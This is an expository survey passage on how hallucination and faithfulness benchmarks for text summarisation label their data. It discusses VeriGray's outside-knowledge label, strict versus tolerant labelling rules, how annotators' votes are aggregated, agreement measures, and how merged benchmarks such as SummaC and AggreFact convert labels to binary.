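In *FaithBench*, agreement between annotators was 0.748 on Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) for the "consistent" and "unwanted" classes. It fell to 0.58 with three classes, where "questionable" was kept separate and "benign" was merged into "consistent". Both figures come from after the annotators discussed their disagreements. Before that, agreement was sometimes as low as 0.

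Looking up outside facts seems to be easier for annotators than the other judgements these labels require. Cao and colleagues report a Fleiss's kappa of 0.809 for their classes, and annotators of XSumFaith agreed more about truth than about hallucination. The *FaithBench* classes instead require annotators to guess what readers would welcome or where people would disagree. CLIFF's kappas are low, at 0.35 for XSum and 0.45 for CNN/DM, even though its test is a simple check against Wikipedia. Its annotators had to find the spans themselves, whereas Cao and colleagues fixed the entities in advance, and that may explain much of the gap.

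### VeriGray: a separate label for outside knowledge

VeriGray, the benchmark by Ding and colleagues, classifies additions by what it takes to verify them rather than by whether they are welcome. In its definitions, $D$ is the source document, $E$ is external knowledge of the world, and $s$ is a summary sentence. $D \vDash s$ means that the document logically implies the sentence, and $D \vDash \neg s$ means that the document implies the sentence is false.

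The annotator follows a decision tree for each sentence. If the sentence contains no factual content, such as an offer to explain more, the annotator labels it No-Fact. Otherwise, the annotator asks whether the document alone implies the sentence. If it does, the annotator chooses between explicit and implicit support. If it doesn't, the annotator checks whether the document contradicts the sentence and whether the document together with external knowledge implies it.

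| Label | Condition | Example for the bridge article |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly-Supported | $D \vDash s$, and every event, relation and state in $s$ has an equivalent in $D$ | The Old Bridge opened in 1931. |
| Implicitly-Supported | $D \vDash s$, but $s$ is not Explicitly-Supported | The Old Bridge has more than one pier. |
| Contradicting | $D \vDash \neg s$ | Engineers found no cracks in the piers. |
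| Out-Dependent | $D \nvDash s$, but $E \cup D \vDash s$ | The Old Bridge crosses the River Linn. |
| Fabricated | $D \nvDash s$, $D \nvDash \neg s$ and $E \cup D \nvDash s$ | The Old Bridge crosses the Thames. |
| Ambiguous | Different readings of $s$ or $D$ give different labels | The council closed the bridge after engineers found cracks on Monday. |

The last example is ambiguous because "on Monday" could go with the closure, which the article supports, or with the discovery of the cracks, which it doesn't. An annotator applies the tree to each plausible reading. If the results differ, the annotator labels the example Ambiguous, which is not an endpoint of the tree, and records the possible classes.

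VeriGray labels a summary sentence "Out-Dependent" when it needs a fact from outside the document. Ding and colleagues illustrate the label with an article about the golfer Jack Nicklaus, which reports that he set a record in 1963 as the youngest wearer of a green jacket and that he "collected his sixth in 1986". A summary says that Nicklaus won the Masters Tournament six times. A golf fan who knows that Masters winners receive a green jacket would call the summary fully supported, while someone who doesn't know the custom would find nothing about the Masters in the quoted passage. The sentence is Out-Dependent because it relies on that custom, so annotators don't have to guess whether a typical reader knows it.

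#### The labelling

Ding and colleagues took their documents and some of their summaries from *FaithBench*, discarded the old labels and added summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B. This gave 412 summaries with 2,044 sentences. Two graduate students who had published on trustworthy AI annotated them. They searched Bing for external evidence and had to cite a reliable web page for every Out-Dependent label. Critics can use the saved pages to see what evidence the annotators relied on.

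After a second annotator had reviewed the labels, five language models checked them using a method adapted from Seo and colleagues' *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), and the annotators looked again at any label that a model disagreed with. This check excluded the Ambiguous labels and the Out-Dependent ones, which are the novelty of the benchmark. Ding and colleagues do not report how often the two annotators agreed independently, so it is hard to tell whether the formal definitions are more reproducible than those of *FaithBench*.

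#### How much falls into the gray zone

Across all models, 76% of the sentences were supported, 63% explicitly and 13% implicitly. About 14% were Fabricated or Contradicting, 8% were Out-Dependent, and fewer than 1% were Ambiguous.

Only about 6% of sentences from GPT-5, since superseded, were Fabricated or Contradicting. Another 15% were Out-Dependent or Ambiguous, tied with DeepSeek-V3 for the highest share of any model. Since Ambiguous sentences are rare, nearly all of the 15% were probably Out-Dependent. A yes-or-no benchmark that allows true additions would put GPT-5's error rate at about 6%, and a strict one at around 20%. For Qwen3-8B, 29% of sentences were Fabricated or Contradicting, so much more of its unsupported content was actually wrong.

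#### How detectors fared

In the first of two tests of existing detectors, Ding and colleagues removed the Out-Dependent, Ambiguous and No-Fact sentences and asked for a binary verdict on the rest. GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 80.0%, and 81.4% when it could search the web pages the annotators had saved. Detectors trained specially for the task did worse, with Lynx 70B reaching 67.2% and MiniCheck 7B 61.8%.

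The second test kept every sentence and ranked the labels from lowest to highest as Contradicting, Out-Dependent and Explicitly-Supported. For every pair of sentences with different labels, a detector loses a full point if it ranks them in the wrong order and half a point if it gives them the same verdict. GPT-5 with the web pages lost 32.6% of the available points. A perfect score is 0, but the detectors' verdicts were binary, so many ties were inevitable. With VeriGray's label proportions, a detector that separated supported from unsupported sentences perfectly would still lose about 18%.

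Language models that could choose among all the labels mostly labelled the Out-Dependent sentences as supported, and identified few of them correctly. Ding and colleagues suggest that the models don't detect when they rely on their own knowledge. If so, they make the same mistake as the annotator from Eastmere who knows the river. Giving GPT-5 the web pages made its Out-Dependent verdicts more precise but did not help it find more of these sentences. Human annotators had already picked out these pages as relevant, so the task was easier than searching the open web.

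A language-model judge that accepts true statements missing from the source would score higher on a benchmark that allows them than on one that counts them as errors, even if it is no better at detecting falsehoods.

### Where common sense ends

VeriGray replaces one unclear boundary with another. Ding and colleagues count knowledge of a language (vocabulary, grammar, and how people use sentences in context) as part of the document, and everything else as external. But "green jacket" arguably has a dictionary sense in golf, meaning the Masters title. If so, the sentence about Nicklaus needs only vocabulary and is supported. Knowing what "green jacket" means is not sharply distinct from knowing a fact about Augusta, where the Masters takes place.

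Strict logic doesn't give a usable boundary between supported and unsupported statements either. The bridge article says only that the council closed the bridge "after" the cracks, but nearly every reader infers that it did so *because* of them. That inference relies on knowledge of what councils do about cracked bridges, so an annotator who followed the definition to the letter would label it Out-Dependent. The same annotator would also put many ordinary paraphrases in that class.

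Most protocols let annotators use some common sense, usually without saying how much, so what counts as common depends on who is annotating. Ding and colleagues criticise a widely used framework by Rashkin and colleagues (2023) for relying on a "generic hearer", because real annotators differ in culture and expertise. The *FaithBench* team met this problem in a pilot, when annotators unfamiliar with European sports struggled with the terminology. The team removed such samples, which made the labelling easier but also took out some of the items on which readers would disagree.

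Even specialists can overlook a summary's reliance on outside knowledge. Another *FaithBench* article is about the shortlist for "this year's" Booker Prize and mentions that the prize is in its 46th year. A summary calls it the 2014 prize. All the *FaithBench* annotators marked this as consistent, but Ding and colleagues label it Out-Dependent because a reader has to know or look up when the 46th prize was awarded. The *FaithBench* annotators were mostly specialists in hallucination detection, so they probably accepted the date because it looked right rather than because they lacked experience.

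### True, outdated or impossible to verify

A class for true additions requires a decision about when they are true. Ramprasad, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains*, split extrinsic errors three ways to deal with this. GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL, both now old, summarised 50 articles each from news, medicine and law. Two experts per field marked the sentences that the source did not support and then chose a category, using web searches:

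- *Factual*, if a search confirmed the information.
- *Factual but outdated*, if a search showed that it had once been accurate.
- *Nonfactual*, if a search could not verify it.

The outdated class is useful for language models because their knowledge stops at some date. If an article refers to "the president" and the model adds the previous president's name, the mistake calls for a different fix than an invented name does, but a binary truth label would give both errors the same label.

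Ramprasad and colleagues define "nonfactual" as inconsistent with world knowledge, but the option their annotators selected meant only that an internet search could not verify the information. Cao and colleagues likewise labelled an entity non-factual if they found nothing online to prove or disprove it, and Cao and Wang treated unverifiable content as an error. All three datasets therefore mislabel facts that are true but obscure. The River Linn is easy to check if it has a Wikipedia page, but the first name of an Eastmere engineer might be correct and appear nowhere online, in which case it would count as false.

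Counting uncheckable additions as errors is a reasonable default, because a summariser that adds an uncheckable name has usually made it up. But the labels then understate how many additions are true, more so for local news than for world politics.

Familiar kinds of addition, such as a first name, can also be false. One article in the study praises a book on autism by "Silberman", without a first name, and a summary attributes it to "Jeffrey Silberman" instead of Steve Silberman, the actual author. One of the two experts categorised the summary sentence as extrinsic because of the first name, and the other categorised it as intrinsic because it also described the award as being for the best book "in the English language". Both categories were defensible, but the form recorded only one per sentence.

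### When human summaries lose points for background

In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) measured how a source-only rule affects judgements of human-written summaries. They compared human reference summaries with those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five datasets. Four automatic methods split each summary into small claims and checked them, normally with access to both the source and the web. In an ablation, Liu and colleagues turned off only the web search.

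When the methods had only the source as evidence, human summaries still beat the average model by 0.063 to 0.065 on four datasets covering Chinese novels, news, conference talks and European law. The exception was SciNews, where people explain research papers to a general audience. Its human summaries scored 0.689, below all five models, which averaged 0.741. Once the methods could search the web again, the human score on SciNews recovered to about the level of the other datasets.

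Liu and colleagues' explanation is that science writers add background. A paper on a protein may never explain what a protein does, because its readers already know, but a news story has to. The source-only check counts that explanation as unsupported. Models stay closer to the paper, so their scores fall less.

This fits the pattern well, but public copies of the human summaries in SciNews may also have contributed. A web search for evidence could find the summary itself, or a story based on it, which would "confirm" whatever the summary contains. GPT-5.4 also judges the claims automatically, and Liu and colleagues do not report a manual count of how many rejected claims were legitimate background. The ablation clearly shows that the choice of evidence can reverse a comparison between people and models, but it is weaker evidence that every point lost on SciNews was undeserved.

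Human summaries kept their lead on the other four datasets under the strict rule, so the penalty depends on the kind of summary as well as who wrote it.

### Changing one criterion in the prompt

The cleanest test of what a source-only criterion does to labels comes from question answering. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, study datasets that pair each question with a short reference answer. Let $a$ be a model's answer, $R$ the reference and $c$ a single claim in the answer. They define two labels, for which 1 means "hallucinated":

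$$y_{\text{faith}} = 1 \text{ if some claim } c \text{ in } a \text{ has } R \nvDash c$$

$$y_{\text{fact}} = 1 \text{ if some claim } c \text{ in } a \text{ has } R \vDash \neg c, \text{ or is specific, checkable and untrue}$$

Suppose a question asks for the capital of France and the reference answer is "Paris". The answers "Lyon" and "Paris, founded in 1887" are hallucinations under both the faithfulness and factual-correctness definitions. "Paris, which lies on the Seine" adds a true detail that is missing from the reference, so it is a hallucination under the faithfulness definition only. Any answer that contradicts the reference is still a hallucination under the factual-correctness definition. If a reference wrongly gave 1931 as the opening year of the Old Bridge, the true answer, 1913, would count as a hallucination under both definitions.

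Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions from three datasets and collected an answer to each from three small models, 900 in total. One annotator labelled all the answers for factual correctness, searching the web where necessary. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of them, and the two agreed with a kappa of 0.808. The first annotator found 499 of the 900 answers free of hallucination.

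Seven language models then judged the same answers with different prompts. One prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference did not support, and told the judge not to use outside knowledge. Another required a contradiction or a false specific detail, and said that correct details missing from the reference were fine. Adding up the errors over all 900 answers gives the following:

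| Judge | Faithfulness prompt: good answers flagged | Faithfulness prompt: hallucinations missed | Correctness prompt: good answers flagged | Correctness prompt: hallucinations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 | 4 | 76 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 | 15 | 58 | 66 |
| GPT-5-nano | 172 | 50 | 65 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 43 | 54 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 278 | 48 | 95 | 122 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 181 | 61 | 51 | 136 |
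| Llama-3-8B | 216 | 108 | 26 | 260 |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 381 of the 499 good answers. The correctness prompt cut that number by four fifths, but GPT-5.4 then missed 43 more hallucinations. Every judge made fewer errors in total with the correctness prompt, though for Llama-3-8B a rise in one kind of error mostly offset the fall in the other.

In the first condition, GPT-5.4 was told to reject anything the reference did not support, and a reference of a few words supports very little, so it was not necessarily judging badly. Claude Opus 4.7 came much closer to the human labels with the same prompt, perhaps because it applied the instruction less literally. Valjakka and colleagues do not determine the cause, and they collected no human faithfulness labels to show which judge followed the prompt better.

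Two further experiments suggest that the criterion made the difference. The correctness prompt was longer and contained a decision tree, so Valjakka and colleagues also gave GPT-5-mini a structured faithfulness prompt and a terse correctness prompt. Changing the criterion had a detectable effect, but changing the structure did not. They also removed the elaborations from answers and reran the faithfulness prompt on the shortened versions. The judge then flagged 23.2% of good answers, down from 52.9%, so added detail accounted for more than half of these errors.

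The effect will be smaller for typical summary sentences, because a news article supports far more than a one-word reference does. Valjakka and colleagues also say that faithfulness is often the right target for summaries. But a strict labelling rule still counts true additions as errors in summarisation, and a better judge does not help, because the best judge of a strict criterion will reject all of them.

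### Strict or tolerant labels

Strict labels are quicker to collect and easier to reproduce, because they don't depend on what a search engine returns that day or on whether a fact is out of date. They also guard against readers mistaking background for something the document reports. For example, if a summary of a drug trial adds the drug's usual dose, the dose may be correct, but a doctor could easily assume that the trial tested it.

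A strict rule may also reject fewer true additions in those fields, because models seem to add less from outside the source there. In the data of Ramprasad and colleagues, experts marked about 13% of summary sentences as inconsistent in news, 11% in law and 4% in medicine. The news errors were more often extrinsic, while the medical and legal errors more often misrepresented the source. Ramprasad and colleagues suspect that models add more to news summaries because their training data includes more news. If so, models trained on more medical text may add more to medical summaries.

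The argument for tolerating true additions starts from what summaries are for. Maynez and colleagues point out that people naturally use background knowledge when they summarise, and that a good sports report shows an understanding of the game. Cao and colleagues make the same case for including Juncker's title, which tells readers why his proposals matter. Professional journalists wrote the summaries in XSum, so a rule that rejects roughly 90% of them does not match what journalists think a summary should be.

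The two labelling approaches would also produce different summarisers. Cao and colleagues used their classifier during training to penalise only the entities it classified as non-factual, so a summariser could keep "European Commission President". With a reward based on strict labels, it would learn to write "Mr Juncker" instead.

The risk of tolerating additions depends on how often they are true, and this has changed. In the BART summaries that Cao and colleagues labelled, an extrinsic entity was about as likely to be false or unverifiable as true. In VeriGray, roughly 70% of the GPT-5 sentences that fell outside the supported classes were true given outside knowledge. The comparison is rough because the first study counted entities and the second counted sentences. As models improve, a strict label becomes weaker evidence that a sentence is false. The remaining false additions may also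 become harder to catch, because they are mixed in with many true ones that look the same.

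## How annotators and voting rules let errors through

A protocol can define "supported" clearly and still produce wrong labels. Annotators overlook errors, and the rule for combining their votes can discard errors that only some of them caught. How often this happens depends partly on how much text each annotator judges at once.

### One verdict or several

Here is a three-sentence summary of the bridge article:

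> Eastmere has closed its Old Bridge. The bridge opened in 1931. Mayor Ana Ruiz found the cracks.

The article supports the first two sentences but not the third. The strict (conjunctive) rule takes the minimum of the sentence labels, whereas a lenient reading takes the mean:

$$\min(1, 1, 0) = 0 \qquad\qquad \frac{1 + 1 + 0}{3} \approx 0.67$$

If an annotator judges each sentence separately, the benchmark's makers have all three values and can apply either rule. An annotator who gives only one verdict on the whole summary has to combine the sentences herself, and nobody can see how she did it. If she finds the summary mostly right and calls it faithful, the benchmark has no record of the mistake about the mayor.

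Researchers have used both rules, sometimes on the same data. In *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) had three crowd workers judge each sentence, took the majority vote and averaged the results across sentences. The bridge summary would score 0.67 under this method. A later benchmark converted their labels with the strict rule, which would label the same summary unfaithful.

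Whole-summary ratings are hard to reproduce. *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Tang, Fabbri and colleagues, 2021) reports a study in which crowd workers rated summaries from 1 to 5. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.22 for XSum and only 0.04 for CNN/DM, which is barely better than chance. Many of the CNN/DM ratings were 4 or 5, so there was little variation for annotators to agree on, but individual workers were also inconsistent. When some of them repeated the task a week later, their ratings changed by 0.92 points on average. Asking workers to pick the best and worst of four summaries raised alpha for CNN/DM to 0.16. However, a ranking can't supply a faithfulness label, because the best of four summaries may still contain an error.

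*LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared whole-summary ratings with clause-by-clause judgments on 120 long summaries of stories and biomedical papers. In the clause-by-clause method, three annotators judged each clause as faithful or not, and the share of faithful clauses was the summary's score. With clause-by-clause judgments, the standard deviation between annotators on a 100-point scale fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for stories, and from 14.0 to 7.8 on average. Both methods ranked the summarisation systems in the same order.

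Some of that improvement comes from averaging, because an annotator's stray mistakes tend to cancel out over many clauses. The whole-summary ratings of stories also came from an earlier project with different annotators. The result is about mean scores, and mistakes do not cancel out under the strict rule, where one clause wrongly marked unfaithful sets the whole summary to 0.

To save work, Krishna and colleagues recommend having annotators judge only a random half of each summary's clauses. The resulting scores ranked summaries much as full annotation did (Kendall's tau between 0.78 and 0.89). But half is far too few for a strict label, because a summary with one bad clause would pass half the time.

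Despite these problems, whole-summary judgments have been the norm for long texts. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers on long-form summarisation and found 44 in which people evaluated the long summaries. In 37 of those, people judged each summary as a whole.

Judging small units takes time, mostly because annotators have to search the source for evidence. Ding and colleagues found this to be the slowest part of labelling VeriGray and gave their annotators a tool that highlights relevant passages. Such highlights may not improve the labels. In a test by Krishna and colleagues with planted errors in story summaries, annotators were right 93% of the time without highlights and 92% with them. Most said afterwards that they had needed to read the whole source anyway. (Those stories ran to about 5,000 words, so highlights could still help with short news articles.)

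### Do labels follow the strict rule?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether human labels for a summary behave more like the minimum or the mean of its sentence-level verdicts. They call a tendency towards the mean "Averaging Bias". Five open-weight language models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, judged every sentence in four benchmarks. For each summary, Zhang and colleagues calculated the minimum and mean of each model's verdicts, then measured which correlated better with the benchmark's label.

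If annotators applied the strict rule and the judge made no mistakes, the minimum would match the labels exactly, for a correlation of 1. The mean would always do worse. For summaries of $M$ sentences, each supported with probability $p$ independently of the others, its correlation $\rho$ with the labels would satisfy

$$\rho^2 = \frac{M p^{M-1}}{1 + p + \dots + p^{M-1}}$$

With three sentences and $p = 0.8$, this gives a correlation of about 0.89. So if the mean does at least as well as the minimum, the labels cannot all follow the strict rule.

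The judge's mistakes can distort the test, because one false alarm in a faithful three-sentence summary lowers the minimum from 1 to 0 but the mean only from 1 to 0.67. An error-prone judge could therefore make the mean look better even if the annotators were perfectly strict. Zhang and colleagues calculated the highest per-sentence error rate the test can tolerate. The limit is 17.5% for AggreFact-CNN (summaries of CNN/DM articles) and 32.2% for AggreFact-Other (the remaining multi-sentence items of LLM-AggreFact). For HaluEval and DiverSumm (a different dataset from Huang and colleagues' DiverseSumm), any error rate below 50% is low enough.

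The recheck that confirmed 22 of 28 flagged sentences as unfaithful was part of a search for wrong labels in all four benchmarks. In the table, "suspicious" summaries are those labelled "faithful" in which all five judges flagged a sentence. An annotator reviewed up to 25 suspicious summaries per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Items | Judges for which the mean beat the minimum | "Faithful" summaries that were suspicious | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
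|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

The confirmed errors vary in seriousness. One summary said that a football team had beaten Arsenal and West Brom in consecutive matches, but the article supported only the win over West Brom. Another ended with a line of website navigation text that invited readers to click for more Manchester United news.

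#### How much the test shows

The correlations are clearest for AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, but these datasets are the least informative about how people label summaries. HaluEval has no human faithfulness labels for its summaries, so there were no annotator judgements to average. It assumes that the CNN/DM reference summaries are faithful and uses ChatGPT to write unfaithful counterparts. Its wrong "faithful" labels come from that unchecked assumption, much like those on the journalists' references in XSumFaith.

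AggreFact-Other consists mostly of answers to questions and other generated text. The software that split it into sentences often produced fragments, and an annotator who checked a sample found 54% of the units unclear or fragmentary. If a judge flags one fragment, the minimum score is 0 regardless of the other sentences, which favours the mean. For two of the judges, the *maximum* correlated better with the labels than the mean or the minimum. Using the maximum means accepting a text if even one of its sentences is supported. No sensible annotator would do that, so the splitting probably explains part of the result.

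On AggreFact-CNN, the correlations for the mean and the minimum never differ by more than about 0.02, well within the margin of error. This doesn't rule out averaging, because when Zhang and colleagues simulated labels for this benchmark with 60% of them following an averaging rule, the gap was still only 0.03.

The condition on judge errors is also not certain to hold. Zhang and colleagues estimated the error rates from 25 summaries per benchmark, and all the estimates are below the limits. According to the main text, the confidence intervals are below the limits too, but the intervals in the appendix extend above the limits for all five judges on AggreFact-CNN and for three on AggreFact-Other.

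The manual review is better evidence that some labels are wrong, even though it is small and was done by one of the paper's authors. Together, the last two columns of the table suggest that at least 1.5% of the "faithful" labels in AggreFact-CNN and 3.5% in DiverSumm are mistaken. The real shares are probably higher, because a summary was flagged only if all five judges marked it unfaithful, and the judges are fairly small models that miss subtle errors.

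It is hard to tell from the correlations whether the labels are wrong because annotators forgave errors or because they missed them. Either way, the summary is labelled "faithful", and a summary with several errors is less likely to get that label than a summary with one, so both causes produce correlations that resemble those from averaging. Missed errors are the better explanation for parts of AggreFact-CNN. CLIFF, which supplies 300 of its summaries, had annotators mark individual spans, and a single marked span made the summary unfaithful. The annotators gave no overall verdict in which they could be lenient towards a mostly correct summary.

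Judging single sentences doesn't remove the problem either. Zhang and colleagues took about 10,000 sentences that people had labelled individually and used a language model to split each into around five smaller claims. All five judges rejected at least one claim in 13.9% of the sentences labelled faithful in one dataset and 9.8% in the other. An annotator reviewed 20 of these rejected sentences and confirmed an error in nine. The errors included a resolution numbered 20-0386 instead of 21-0386 and a vote reported as unanimous when the source recorded only that "the ayes have it".

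### Majority, unanimity and a single objection

Benchmarks use several annotators per item so that one person can catch what another misses. Whether this works depends on how the votes are combined. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo judge a new summary of the bridge article, with 1 for supported and 0 for unsupported:

| Sentence | Ann | Ben | Cleo | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastmere has closed its Old Bridge. | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
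| The Old Bridge crosses the River Linn. | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mayor Ana Ruiz found the cracks. | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Whole summary, by the strict rule | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Ann notices that the article never mentions the river, and Ben notices that engineers found the cracks. If the majority decides each sentence, both are outvoted, all three sentences count as supported, and the summary is labelled faithful. But if the same votes are first combined into each annotator's verdict on the whole summary, as in the last row, Ann and Ben both reject it and the majority correctly labels it unfaithful.

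The summary is unfaithful in either order if one objection is enough to reject it, and faithful in either order if all three annotators have to object.

A rule requiring unanimity can therefore make a summary either harder to reject or harder to accept. In XSumFaith, a summary counts as hallucinated only if all three annotators marked at least one word in common, so they must be unanimous to reject it. Honovich and colleagues accepted a summary only if every expert gave it a 5 on a scale from 1 to 5.

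These rules trade missed errors against false alarms. As an illustration, suppose every annotator misses 30% of unsupported sentences and wrongly flags 5% of supported ones, and that their mistakes are independent:

| Votes needed to reject a sentence | Unsupported sentences missed | Supported sentences rejected | Fully supported ten-sentence summaries rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 2.7% | 14.3% | 78.5% |
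| Two of three | 21.6% | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| Three of three | 65.7% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Rejecting a sentence on one vote catches nearly every error. But combined with the strict rule, it also rejects most error-free long summaries, because each sentence adds another chance of a false alarm.

Real annotators can raise far more false alarms than this. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) paid 124 crowd workers to mark errors in short hotel highlights written by a language model. Only 24% passed the attention checks. Experts examined 60 of the marked spans and found no error in 32 of them. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a detail in a long hotel description marked it as an error. With annotators like these, a one-vote rule would add many false errors to a benchmark.

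For another set of highlights, Schmidtová and colleagues labelled each item with the share of annotators who reported a hallucination, without applying a cut-off. About 20 annotators who had passed an attention check judged each item. These labels record the disagreement that a binary label discards, but calculating balanced accuracy still requires choosing a threshold.

Adding annotators helps a majority vote only if each one is more likely than not to catch the error. If a subtle error escapes 60% of annotators, a majority vote will miss it 65% of the time with three annotators and 73% of the time with nine, even though the larger panel would make the wrong label look more reliable.

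### What agreement can show

Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, measured how many crowd workers it takes to match more careful annotators. Two people from their lab labelled the 140 sentences of 50 summaries, and the team collected 14 crowd labels for each sentence. They merged the crowd labels using a statistical model that accounts for each worker's reliability. Agreement with the lab labels was already substantial with three workers and levelled off at nine, where Cohen's kappa was 0.74.

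Kryściński and colleagues cite this result differently, reporting that agreement between annotators reached 0.75 only with 12 annotations per example. The original paper gives 0.74 with nine workers, and that figure measures how well the merged crowd labels match the lab's, not how well workers agree with each other. Their practical lesson doesn't depend on the exact number, because their own crowdsourced labels were too unreliable to use. They labelled 1,434 sentences themselves instead.

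Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, did better with only three workers per sentence. Workers took a tutorial, had to score above 85% on a qualification test, and were checked throughout the job with planted errors. They saw each sentence in the context of its summary and decided whether it was factual. If it wasn't, they chose the type of error from a list that included a wrong entity, a pronoun with no clear referent and information missing from the article. A majority vote decided whether each sentence was factual, and a summary was labelled non-factual if any of its sentences was.

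On 201 sentences, the majority label agreed with one expert's label at a kappa of 0.86. Agreement among the workers was lower, at 0.58. Both figures can hold because a majority vote removes many individual slips. On average, 91% of workers sided with the majority, which with three workers per sentence means that about 27% of the sentences had a split vote. A rule that rejects a sentence on one vote and a rule that rejects it only on three would label all of those sentences differently.

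Good agreement with experts does not settle how many errors there are. Both Falke and colleagues and Pagnoni and colleagues tested two of the same summarisation systems on CNN/DM, and both counted a summary as incorrect if it had one incorrect sentence. Their error rates are far apart:

| System | Incorrect summaries, Falke and colleagues | Incorrect summaries, Pagnoni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
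| Pointer-generator | 8% | 26% |
| Bottom-up | 25% | 62% |

The two teams sampled different articles, but chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large. The protocols probably explain much of the difference. Falke and colleagues asked whether a sentence was "correct given the information in the article". Pagnoni and colleagues gave workers a list of problems to look for, including unclear pronouns and grammar bad enough to make a sentence meaningless. An annotator who marks an unclear pronoun as an error and one who lets it pass can each agree perfectly with an expert who follows that annotator's instructions.

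Annotators can also agree on a label that doesn't measure what its name suggests. Pagnoni and colleagues call their labels "factual", but they check summaries only against the article, so their annotators would all be right to mark the sentence about the River Linn as not factual, even though it is true. High agreement within one project doesn't guarantee agreement with another either. FRANK's labels sometimes conflict with XSumFaith's for the same summaries.

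### Different annotators find different errors

*STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) had several groups of people check the same 96 summaries of 32 short stories posted on Reddit. The summaries were written by language models that have all since been superseded.

The choice of workers greatly affected the results. When four Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judged each summary as a whole, and three had to accept it, 97% of the summaries were labelled faithful. With four workers from the freelancing site Upwork, the figure was 64%. Subbiah and colleagues advise against using Mechanical Turk for this task. However, Pagnoni and colleagues also recruited workers there and found many errors, so training and screening may matter as much as the platform.

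Subbiah and colleagues then compared three more careful protocols:

- Three Upwork workers judged each sentence and explained any error they found. A summary was unfaithful if at least two of them rejected the same sentence.
- Three of the paper's authors, acting as experts, judged each summary as a whole and discussed their disagreements until they agreed.
- In a hybrid protocol, GPT-4 listed possible inconsistencies, and three other Upwork workers considered the list before judging the summary.

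The final labels count a summary as unfaithful if the sentence-level workers or the experts rejected it, or if the hybrid workers did and the authors confirmed the error on review. The published percentages give these counts:

| Protocol | Summaries rejected | Unfaithful in the final labels | Unfaithful summaries missed (of 60) | Found by this protocol only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence by sentence | 35 | 35 | 25 | 2 |
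| Experts | 43 | 43 | 17 | 4 |
| Hybrid | 65 | 50 | 10 | 6 |

Choosing the protocol with the highest agreement would have meant choosing the one that missed the most errors. The sentence-level workers agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.85, but missed 25 of the 60 unfaithful summaries. By their labels, 63.5% of the summaries were faithful, compared with 37.5% after the labels were merged. The experts missed fewer, although all three had initially agreed on only 46% of the summaries. Their kappa of 0.27 is for whole summaries, so it isn't directly comparable with the workers' kappa.

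The errors that people missed tended to be small. In one story, a man turns the protagonist down and his husband then calls her a Karen, but the summary has the same man do both. Only the hybrid protocol caught this. In another, the summary switches between pronouns for a male narrator, which only the sentence-level workers caught. Readers can easily skim past such errors, but nobody disputes them once someone points them out.

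The hybrid protocol found the most errors but also raised the most false alarms. The authors rejected its verdict on 15 summaries. In one case, GPT-4 objected that a character was not the victim of a curse because the curse had been aimed at her father. The workers accepted this objection, although the character says that the curse condemned her to her way of life. The reviewers overruled them. The labels need such a review before use, but the review adds another human judgment that may be wrong.

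The other two rows have no false alarms only because Subbiah and colleagues accepted every error that the sentence-level workers and the experts reported. The count of 60 may therefore include some faithful summaries. It probably also leaves out some unfaithful ones, because each protocol found errors that the other two missed, and a fourth might find more. The numbers would be different for news, because news articles state most facts outright and readers have less to interpret.

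## How merging datasets changes the labels

The datasets in the previous sections variously record marked spans, types of error, ratings from 1 to 5, or a yes or no for each sentence. Testing one metric on all of them requires labels in a common format, which four merged benchmarks supply. Laban and colleagues combined six datasets of news summaries in SummaC. *TRUE* combines eleven datasets, five of summaries and the rest of dialogue, paraphrases and claims about Wikipedia. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) extended SummaC to nine datasets to create AggreFact. LLM-AggreFact, released with *MiniCheck*, keeps only the AggreFact summaries by newer systems and adds dialogue summaries, answers to questions and claims from Wikipedia.

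All four reduce each item to a single binary label. The conversion can change what a label means, even if every annotator did the original task perfectly.

### Why the labels became binary

Before SummaC, each dataset came with its own way of scoring metrics. One team tested whether a metric ranked a consistent summary above an inconsistent one. Others reported correlations with human judgments, and another used balanced accuracy. Nobody could compare results across datasets. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that correlation needs no threshold and can use the whole range of a rating scale, but they chose binary labels because they regard detecting inconsistency as a classification task.

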